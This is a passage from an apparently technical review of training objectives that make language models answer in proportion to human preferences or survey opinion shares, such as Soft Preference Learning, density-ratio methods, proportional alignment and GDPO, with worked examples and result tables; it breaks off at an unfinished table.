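$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms add an average of $C_1 + kC_2$ over the policy's answers, which is the same for every policy. The remaining term, $-\log\pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, so the objective is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)]$. This equals $\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so the target $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. In the example, $r_i - \log\pi_i$ equals $\log 10$ for all three answers when their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, so moving probability between them cannot increase the objective.

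The usual KL penalty has the same optimum if $\beta=1$ and the reference policy is uniform. Real reference policies are far from uniform, and an uneven one shifts the result, as it did with two answers. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 10%, 10% and 80%, the optimal policy would choose them with probabilities 21%, 12% and 67%. Xiao and colleagues show that switching to another f-divergence does not help, because the reference probability remains a factor in the optimum.

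### Keeping the text readable

Removing the reference policy can severely degrade a model's text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy term, the model stopped producing natural sentences. Its perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability it gave to each token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the plain entropy term and 5.48 under standard training.

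The failure occurs because there are so many possible strings. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Even if a million sensible answers each had a reward 50 points higher than gibberish, almost all the probability would still be on gibberish.

The conditional version of the method uses the entropy term $-\log\pi$ only for plausible answers, meaning those with a probability of at least $m$ under the reference policy. Other answers get the usual term $-\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the optimum, a plausible answer has weight $e^{r}$ and an implausible one has weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$. Plausible answers therefore keep the ratios 5:3:2 among themselves, while each string of gibberish gets a tiny weight.

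Xiao and colleagues tested this on a version of HH-RLHF with 112,000 training examples. For pairs of generated answers, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's predicted preference. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with $\beta=1$.

| Training | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
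| Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Conditional, $m=0.5$ | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Conditional, $m=0.3$ | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Conditional, $m=0.1$ | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best divergence, 1.57, is 29% lower than under standard training, and for OPT-1.3B the divergence fell by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. But 1.57 is still a poor match. If the reward model preferred one answer by 90–10, a policy that gave both answers the same probability would have a divergence of only 0.51. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the problem, because two answers of different lengths can differ enormously in probability even when people like them about equally.

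With $m=0.3$, the average answer length more than doubled while the reported entropy fell, which is odd for a method that rewards entropy. The entropy figures are too small for whole answers this long, so they are presumably averages per token. Multiplying them by length then gives a total of about 200 for the conditional method and 113 for standard training, so the policy seems to have gained entropy by writing more.

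The thresholds also look like token-level values, since a whole answer of a hundred tokens hardly ever has a probability of 0.3. If the code applies them token by token, the theorem about whole answers does not directly cover the experiments. The paper also reports runs with $\beta=0.1$, but these divide the reward by $\beta$, which sharpens the target. In the example, the target would become 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%.

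### Separate weights for diversity and the reference

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, keeps the reference policy but reduces its influence. The KL penalty is the difference between a cross-entropy and an entropy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ is high when the policy gives answers that the reference policy considers unlikely. Standard training multiplies both parts by $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$ and maximises

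$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For one answer, the terms inside the average are $r + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \alpha\log\pi$. Dividing by $\alpha$ turns this into the preference-matching problem with a modified reward, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers standard training, and $\alpha=1$ with $\beta=0$ gives preference matching. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy still affects the result, but only through the tenth root of its probabilities. The uneven reference of 10%, 10% and 80% then gives 48%, 29% and 24%, close to the strengths.

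The method also has a version that needs no reward model. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

which is the DPO loss when $\alpha=\beta$.

The optimum is also the optimal DPO policy raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore describe $\alpha/\beta$ as a global temperature, which never reverses the order of whole answers by probability. Ordinary temperature can, because it flattens the distribution of each token separately. Suppose one answer starts with a word of probability 0.55 and continues with one of probability 0.9, while another starts with a word of probability 0.45 and has only one possible continuation. The first answer is more likely, at 0.495 against 0.45, but at an ordinary temperature of 2 the second is more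 likely, at 0.47 against 0.39.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality, which gives nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and on six it also did better than every sampling method they tried. High ordinary temperatures produced mostly nonsense, while high global temperatures lowered quality more gradually.

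Diversity also helped with hard problems. On the hardest group of GSM8K questions, with 128 attempts per question, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a tuned temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium questions, standard DPO was best.

These results say little about proportional answers, because the best settings were usually far from $\alpha=1$. For $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference, the example gives:

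| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Global temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A global temperature of 1.2 did well throughout the mathematics tests, but it would give the 30% answer a 1.4% share. Slocum and colleagues say performance is best somewhere between standard training and full proportionality, so a developer who wants proportional answers should expect to lose some quality.

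### Assuming a target policy

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) drops reward maximisation as the starting point. It assumes that an ideal policy $\pi^*$ exists, and that the odds of people preferring one answer to another depend on how likely $\pi^*$ is to give each:

$$\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Alignment then becomes the statistical problem of estimating $\pi^*$ from comparisons. The developer chooses the exponent $\gamma$, typically between 0 and 1. Comparisons cannot determine it, because they reveal only the ratios of $\pi^*(y\mid x)^\gamma$. In the example, the ideal policy is 50%, 30% and 20% when $\gamma=1$, and 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01% when $\gamma=0.1$. The theory can therefore justify either proportional answers or near-collapse as the "true" target.

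The paper derives three objectives from this assumption. Preference maximum likelihood minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\log(\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x))\big)$, which is DPO without the reference terms. Preference distillation fits a reward model, then trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's predicted preference for each pair instead of a single winning label. The third objective minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to an estimate of $\pi^*$, which amounts to maximising the learned reward plus $\gamma$ times the policy's entropy. In practice, all three add a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. With this penalty, the third objective is the same as Soft Preference Learning with an entropy weight of $\beta+\gamma$.

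For $n$ comparisons, the bound for preference maximum likelihood without a KL penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \lesssim \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $\Pi$ is a finite set of candidate policies that must contain $\pi^*$, and $C$ measures how well the answers in the dataset cover those that $\pi^*$ would give. Doubling the data halves the bound, while choosing $\gamma=0.1$ instead of 1 multiplies the factor $1/\gamma^2$ by 100. The bound also hides a constant that can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

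Ordinary RLHF has no such guarantee under the same assumption. With a fixed $\beta$, it stays tied to the reference policy no matter how much data it gets, and if $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it collapses. In a small simulation, RLHF's error levelled off as the data grew, while the error of the reverse-KL objective kept falling.

The reverse-KL bound is tighter because it requires good coverage only for the reward model. The paper presents this as a theoretical explanation of why RLHF often outperforms DPO. This is plausible, but a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error.

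The experiments compared each objective with its closest existing method. One of these existing methods, REBEL, trains the policy to match differences in learned reward. The summarisation column gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 column is corrected for length.

| Method | Summarisation, Pythia-6.9B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
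| DPO | 55.6% | 44.7% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 59.0% | 53.2% |
| REBEL | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Preference distillation | 83.9% | 54.5% |
| RLHF | 82.0% | – |
| Reverse KL | 84.0% | – |

The new objectives won every comparison in the table, though their lead over REBEL and RLHF is small. A win rate measures how good the answers are, so the results do not show whether any policy came close to $\pi^*$ as a distribution.

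### The distribution of chosen answers

Other methods avoid the Bradley-Terry model and aim at something directly visible in the data, the distribution $p^+$ of answers that people marked as good. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, call their method DDRO. It needs only separate collections of good and bad answers, without pairs. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture,

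$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$$

where $p^-$ is the distribution of bad answers and $t$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that people mark as good.

In the example with equally common pairs, half the answers win, so $t=1/2$. The three answers make up 44.6%, 32.5% and 22.9% of the winners, and 22.0%, 34.2% and 43.8% of the losers. Each answer's two shares average one third, so the assumption holds.

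DDRO estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$ by training the policy as part of a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. For $t=1/2$, its logistic loss is, apart from a constant,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^-}\big[\log\big(2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ should fit the good answers, while what remains of the reference policy should fit the bad ones. Both conditions hold when $\pi_\theta=p^+$. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy approaches $p^+$ however people's preferences are structured, even if they are cyclic.

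But $p^+$ may not be the distribution a developer wants. If everyone ranks three answers A, B, C in that order, A wins two of the three pairs and B wins the third, so $p^+$ gives 67% to A and 33% to B, although nobody's favourite is B. The mixture assumption caps $p^+$ at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/t$, so with $t=1/2$ no answer can more than double its reference probability, even if everyone ranks it first.

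The loss is also hard to minimise. It goes to infinity as the policy's probability for a bad answer approaches twice the reference probability, and Higuchi and Suzuki observed sudden spikes in the gradient. Their practical version passes each training example's loss through the function $\log\sigma$, which limits the spikes. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the convergence guarantee no longer applies to the modified loss. Without the KL penalty, the modified loss in the example is lowest at about 67%, 31% and 2%, instead of 45%, 32% and 23%.

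Their successor method, RDRO, instead estimates the ratio $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which cannot exceed $1/t$. With $T = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\varphi(T)=\log(1+e^T)$, each good answer contributes $(1+t)\varphi(T) - T$ to the loss and each bad answer contributes $(1-t)\varphi(T)$. Each example's weight in the gradient is bounded. A good answer's weight reaches zero when the policy's probability for it is $1/t$ times the reference probability, so training stops raising the answer's probability at that point. The loss again has its minimum at $p^+$.

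For both methods, the bound on the squared error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. DDRO's bound also contains the factor $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any answer it can produce. For long answers, this factor is so large that the bound is useless. RDRO's bound doesn't have this factor, but squared error is a weak measure for text. If two policies give every answer a probability below $10^{-20}$, the squared difference between their probabilities for any one answer is below $10^{-40}$, whether or not the policies express the same opinions.

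In experiments with Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, DDRO matched or beat KTO and another method for unpaired data on four of five benchmarks, though KTO was slightly better on AlpacaEval. DDRO also matched or slightly beat DPO without using the information about which answers were paired. Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with DDRO and KTO on two datasets: UF-G, which has one labelled answer per prompt, and MIX-14K, which has a good and a bad answer per prompt. They measured length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

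| Method | Qwen-3B, UF-G | Llama-8B, UF-G | Qwen-3B, MIX-14K | Llama-8B, MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.9 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| DDRO | 7.9 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | 8.9 | 17.3 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| DPO | – | – | 12.4 | 16.0 |

RDRO had its clearest advantage on UF-G. On MIX-14K, DPO was much better with the smaller model, perhaps because DPO uses the pairs. Both density-ratio methods assume that $t$ is the same for every prompt, which Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge may be false for these datasets. The assumption also requires the answers to come from the reference policy, but the experiments used existing collections. The policies may therefore have improved without approaching the intended distribution.

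A training objective can estimate a distance between distributions without making the policy answer in proportion to preferences. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a policy with an objective that estimates an f-divergence between answers with above-average and below-average rewards. With the link functions they recommend, repeated training concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest reward, which in the example means answering A every time.

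### Shares of first choices

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines proportionality by people's favourite answers. Each person has a complete ranking of the answers, and $w_i$ is the share who rank answer $i$ first. Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer would match these shares exactly. But pairwise comparisons do not determine the shares, so a method that relies on them can at best limit the error.

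Their main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires $\pi(y_i)/w_i$ to stay above some positive level for every group, so that no group loses its whole share. A second axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The other two axioms are standard in voting theory. Monotonicity means moving an answer up in people's rankings never lowers its probability. Pareto efficiency means if everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it.

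The method starts from an upper bound on each share. Everyone whose favourite is $i$ prefers it to every rival, so $w_i$ cannot exceed the answer's worst head-to-head result:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j\ne i} P(y_i\succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, the worst results $u_i$ are 62.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 28.6% for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.286, gives 48.6%, 29.2% and 22.2%. Since no true share exceeds $u_i$, every group gets at least $1/1.286$, or about 78%, of its proper share.

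Even in this simple case, the figure of 50% for A depends on the Plackett-Luce model. The three pairwise splits alone are compatible with A being the favourite of anywhere from 34% to 62.5% of people. At the lower end, B is the most common favourite, at 37.5%.

With two answers, the rule reproduces the split exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share. The earlier population, split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, is an example. It divides evenly on every pair, so the rule gives each answer one third, including B, which is nobody's favourite. The supporters of A and C therefore each get two thirds of their share, which is the limit for three answers.

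The limit on manipulation is loose in general. A group with share $w$ may be able to raise its favourite's probability to $(1+w)/2$, which is 60% for a group of 20%. A tighter bound is $u/(u+1-w)$, where $u$ is the answer's worst result when everyone reports honestly. If C's supporters make up 20% of the population in the example, they can raise its probability from 22.2% to at most 26.3%.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other by majority, as A does in the example. A method that always chooses it gives the supporters of B and C nothing. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{bu_i}$ and rescaling, so that a larger $b$ favours the strongest answer more. With $b=10$, the probabilities in the example become 94%, 5% and 1%.

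The first test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 sampled comparisons. RLHF without a KL penalty won 77.8% of comparisons with a random recommendation, but the worst-served group got none of its share. The proportional rule won 59.9% and gave every group at least 49% of its share.

The language-model results were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on synthetic questions about favourite colours with ten possible answers, and on instructions where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of groups that differed in expertise or style.

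| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest share received, proportional | Lowest share received, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |

The last two columns show how much of its proper share the worst-served group received, as a percentage. On colours, the proportional method raised this from 0% to 8.8%, but its win rate was 24 points lower. On expertise, the two methods hardly differed. GPT-4.1 also classified the generated answers in the instruction tests, which added noise to the measured shares.

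### Distribution matching outside preference data

Training a language model towards a chosen distribution predates these methods. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) uses energy-based models, which score whole texts without requiring the scores to sum to one. A developer could, for example, require half of all generated biographies to be about women while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. The solution multiplies the original probability of each text by an exponential function of its features. *FlowRL* (2025) applies distribution matching to reasoning, training the policy to spread probability over solutions according to their rewards instead of maximising the average reward. It reports average gains on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods that maximise reward. Its rewards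 measure success at mathematics and programming, so the target distribution does not reflect how many people prefer an answer.

### Opinions with many phrasings

Most of these objectives treat every distinct text as a separate answer, so an opinion can gain weight just because there are more ways to express it. Suppose C has four equally good phrasings while A and B have one each. Preference matching gives each phrasing of C a strength of 2, so the total strengths of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 8. C's share is 50%, up from 20% with one phrasing, even though people's preferences have not changed.

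The reference policy normally corrects for this, because it divides an opinion's probability among its phrasings. If $k$ phrasings share the probability equally, Soft Preference Learning multiplies the opinion's total weight by $k^{1-\beta/\alpha}$. Under standard training, where $\alpha=\beta$, the number of phrasings has no effect. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, four phrasings multiply C's weight by 3.5 and raise its share to 47%. Xiao and colleagues regard the reference policy's influence as a bias, but it also keeps an opinion from gaining weight just because it can be phrased in more ways. Removing that influence may partly explain why their policies wrote longer answers, since the number of possible phrasings grows with length.

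The rule of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness. If people are indifferent between the four phrasings of C, each phrasing has the same worst result as C had with only one, and C's combined share rises from 22% to 53%. Density-ratio methods avoid this problem because several phrasings together make up the same share of the chosen answers as a single phrasing would, but their target depends on how often the reference policy expresses each opinion.

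A more general remedy is to group answers by meaning and apply the target to the groups. Slocum and colleagues suggest adding diversity measures based on embeddings or language-model judges to preference training, but leave this to future work. Until that work is done, proportional objectives are easiest to justify for questions with a fixed list of options.

### Questions with one correct answer

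Sharpening is useful when the minority is mistaken. If A is the correct answer, a policy that matches the strengths is right only half the time, while the sharpened policy is right 99.4% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. That is the right restriction, but their objective doesn't identify those prompts. The conditional version tests only whether a text is plausible, which doesn't establish whether the question has a correct answer.

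Softer training need not make a model less accurate if the system gives its most probable answer, which is A whether the model assigns A a probability of 50% or 99.4%. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, Soft Preference Learning was about as accurate as DPO, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A developer could therefore use the most probable answer for factual questions and sample answers for questions of opinion.

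This is harder with long answers, because nobody can list all the possible answers to find the most probable one. In the mathematics experiments, higher temperatures lowered the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, and the extra diversity helped only on hard problems with many attempts. A user who asks a factual question once and cannot check the answer gets lower accuracy and no benefit from the diversity.

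## Matching the spread of opinion within a group

A survey can measure the share of a group that holds each view, which pairwise comparisons leave uncertain. Training can then compare those shares directly with the probabilities a policy gives to the same views. But people usually want a chatbot to answer in sentences, and there are countless ways to phrase one view.

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making the policy output a view before its answer. The method is called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), an abbreviation also used for unrelated training methods.

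### A stated belief, then an answer

Yao and colleagues call the view a belief, meaning the degree to which someone agrees with a statement. The policy first generates a belief $b$ and then an answer $y$ that depends on it:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid b,x)$$

Each belief starts with one of six special tokens, ranging roughly from disagreement to agreement, followed by a short description such as "Very bad job". Training compares the policy's probabilities for these six tokens with the group's shares $p^*(b\mid x)$, so the number of ways to phrase an answer no longer matters.

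The loss has two parts. The first is a calibration loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{cal}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(b_0\mid x)\,\|\,p^*(b\mid x)\big) - \log\pi(b\mid x)$$

Here $b_0$ is the belief's special token and $b$ is the full belief in one training example. Beliefs appear in the examples in the same proportions as in the group, so both terms push the policy towards those proportions.

The second part is the DPO loss with the chosen belief added to the prompt, so it uses $\pi(y\mid x,b)$ in place of $\pi(y\mid x)$ for both the trained and the reference policy.

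### One question from training to sampling

In one question in the data, people rate the European Union's response to climate change. Of the group, 6% say "very good job", 56% "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job" and 8% "very bad job", while 6% don't know or refuse to answer.

To turn such questions into dialogues, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question in several styles and write an answer for every option. They then built preference pairs by drawing the chosen belief in proportion to the shares and the rejected one at random from the other options. For this question, "somewhat good" is therefore chosen over "very bad" in 14% of the pairs, and the reverse is true in 2%.

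Ordinary DPO trains on both kinds of pair and amplifies the 7-to-1 split. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used here, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two answers by $7^{10}$. If the reference policy already matches the survey, the optimal policy answers "somewhat good" 99.99% of the time.

GDPO removes the conflict. Once the policy has stated "very bad job", the preferred answer in every pair is the one that expresses this belief. Sharpening is then useful because it makes the answer fit the belief. The calibration loss separately pushes the probability of stating "very bad job" towards 8%.

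Nobody's answer to this question falls into the class for neutral views, so $p^*$ is zero there. The KL divergence in the calibration formula, as written, is therefore infinite if the policy gives that class any probability. The code presumably avoids this by swapping the arguments or smoothing the target.

At sampling time, the policy draws a belief and then writes an answer that matches it. In 100 draws, a perfectly calibrated policy would answer "somewhat good" about 56 times and "very bad" about 8 times. Yao and colleagues show one output per method for GPT-2 Large. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers gave "somewhat good", DPO gave "about right", which was not an option, and GDPO gave "very bad". A single draw gives almost no information about frequencies, and a policy that always answered "very bad" could have produced the same output as GDPO. That output is therefore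 weak evidence that GDPO represents minorities fairly, although Yao and colleagues present it as a sign of this.

### Why minority margins fall under DPO

The training curves are better evidence of how DPO affects minority beliefs. For each test pair, Yao and colleagues computed the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. They separated pairs whose chosen answer expressed the most common belief from those whose chosen answer expressed the least common one. During DPO training of both GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the majority margins rose, while the minority margins stayed negative and fell further. Under GDPO, both sets of margins rose.

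Yao and colleagues attribute this to opposite preferences partly cancelling in the loss. However, the minority margin is also negative when the model predicts the split correctly. If the implicit rewards reproduce the 7-to-1 split exactly, the margin is $\log 7$, or 1.95, when "somewhat good" is the chosen answer and −1.95 when "very bad" is.

The rise under GDPO also means something different, because GDPO's loss compares answers after the belief is given. The rise suggests that the policy has learned to write a critical answer after stating a critical belief. The Jensen-Shannon distance separately measures how often the policy states that belief.

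### Results for GDPO

The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B, with a separate model for each country. The first three columns of figures show the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the policy's beliefs and the country's survey answers. The last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge found that the answer expressed the stated belief.

| Method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa | Answer fits belief, United States |
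|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 47.1% |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 46.9% |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

Training the SFT model with DPO nearly tripled the distance in the United States, while training it with GDPO almost halved it. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of GDPO's loss alone, the calibration loss greatly reduced the distance and the preference loss did not.

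The last column shows that even with GDPO, about 42% of the answers did not express the belief that came before them. This is a serious limitation because the distances in the table cover only the beliefs. Someone who reads only the answers could see the beliefs in quite different proportions.

In a second task, the policy gave a film a rating from 1 to 5 and then wrote a review to justify it. Both the ratings and the reviews in the data came from Amazon users and covered 692 films. GDPO again had the lowest distance and the best fit between rating and review.

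GDPO adds little training time, with a GPT-2 Large epoch taking 15.5 minutes instead of 13.3. But the larger of the two models tested has only 2.8 billion parameters, the opinion dialogues are synthetic, and every group needs its own model. GDPO also needs labels for the belief behind each answer, which most preference datasets lack. Yao and colleagues suggest having a language model infer the beliefs. In a trial on 300 examples from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o produced statements such as "Ensure accuracy, relevance, and clarity in all information". Few people would dispute such statements, so it is hard to see how they could be used to estimate what share of a population holds each belief.

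### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If the calibration loss does most of the work, a developer who only needs the right proportions can leave out the preference pairs. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B Instruct this way on OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions introduced by *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The model reads a question with lettered options, and training compares its probabilities for the letters with the shares of people who chose them. The loss is the cross-entropy

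$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the human share for option $i$ and $q_i$ the model's probability.

The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on test questions afterwards. Choosing one sampling temperature for all questions, to flatten overconfident answers, achieved much of this improvement without training, reducing the distance to 0.17. A separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but finding it requires the human answers in advance. Temperature also cannot change which option the model considers most likely. Earlier, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) found a small effect of the same kind with GPT-3.5. On the dataset where annotators disagreed most about offensive text, raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.12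 to 0.09.

One model can also serve many groups if the prompt names the group. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 US survey questions and the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income, religion and party. On OpinionQA questions outside the training data, the distance fell from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B. Guessing that all options are equally popular gives 0.178, only slightly worse than Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning.

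The gain depended on training on the full distribution. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, the distance was 0.163 and most of the improvement disappeared. Copying each question 100 times, with answers in the observed proportions, gave a distance of 0.107, almost the same as using the shares directly.

### Transfer to new topics, groups and countries

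Jo also trained on one topic at a time and tested on seven others, including religion, politics, gender and technology. Results improved for all but one combination. Some of the largest gains came from training on questions about COVID or politics and testing on trust in institutions. These cases fit Jo's conclusion that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. But part of the transfer may come from learning to be less confident about any survey question, since a single temperature accounted for more than half of the total gain in the main experiment.

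Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, ran a control that helps separate these effects. They trained models to predict how each country answered the World Values Survey, then replaced the country in the test prompts with a random one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, similarity to the true answers, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.613 before training and 0.823 after. With a random country in the prompt, it was still 0.786. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions.

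The same model also did worse on new questions than in new countries, scoring about 0.78 on unfamiliar questions and 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in countries left out of training. Its predictions varied less from country to country than people's answers did.

Suh and colleagues found clearer signs that a model can learn differences between groups. Their training data included only two education levels, yet the model's predictions differed across all six levels in roughly the way people's answers do. Fine-tuning closed on average 43% of the gap between the model's score before fine-tuning and the best score sampling error allows for groups left out of training, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

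### Side effects of the training

After training on survey data, Jo's model was less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. It was also less certain of its answers. Jo suspects that the model learned to spread probability over the letters A to D and carried this over to questions where only one letter is correct.

This model's free-text answers showed no discernible change, even on the death penalty and universal healthcare. That is reassuring about side effects but discouraging for pluralism, because a user who asks in ordinary words may get the same opinions as before. Dierking and colleagues found that multiple-choice training did change free-text answers, but they had trained models towards one side of an issue, which may push a model harder than copying a population's proportions does.

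Jo ran a second experiment with open answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." Total variation distance on test questions fell by 7 points to 0.67, which is still a poor match. The model improved on MMLU but lost creative ability. It broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without their punchlines, though these jokes were more varied than the original model's complete ones. The training answers were only a few words long and finished with an end marker, so the model may mainly have learned to stop too soon.

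Training for one group can also make predictions worse for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to play 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States and rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on other survey questions for the five personas it matched worst, all American. The Wasserstein distance fell by an average of 16.8% for those five and by 10.4% for Slovak personas, but rose by 50.2% for Chinese personas. The average change over all personas outside the training set was not statistically significant, so the damage appeared only in the country-level results.

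The paper argues that training moved every persona's answers up the scale. This helped the American and Slovak personas, who are relatively religious, and hurt the Chinese personas, since 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, the same procedure increased the distance for its own five target personas by 13.9%.

Czolgowski and Iyasele measure whole distributions but train only on each group's most common answer. For the climate question, the model would be trained only on "somewhat good", even though 38% of people answered differently. Their results therefore suggest that narrow training on a few groups is risky, but they are a weak test of distributional training.

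### Learning from many single answers

With enough individual answers, a model can be trained to match a group's spread of opinion without a table showing what share of the group gave each answer. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks that have many valid outputs, including survey responses, personal preferences, poems and random draws. Each training example contains a task description and a series of outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. Because the first output has none before it, the model can only learn to predict the overall distribution there, while later outputs teach it to adjust to a particular person or source.

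They train for a single pass through the data. With repeated passes, a model could memorise which answer followed which prompt and stop learning the proportions.

The test covered three models and seven datasets not used in training. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions.

| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
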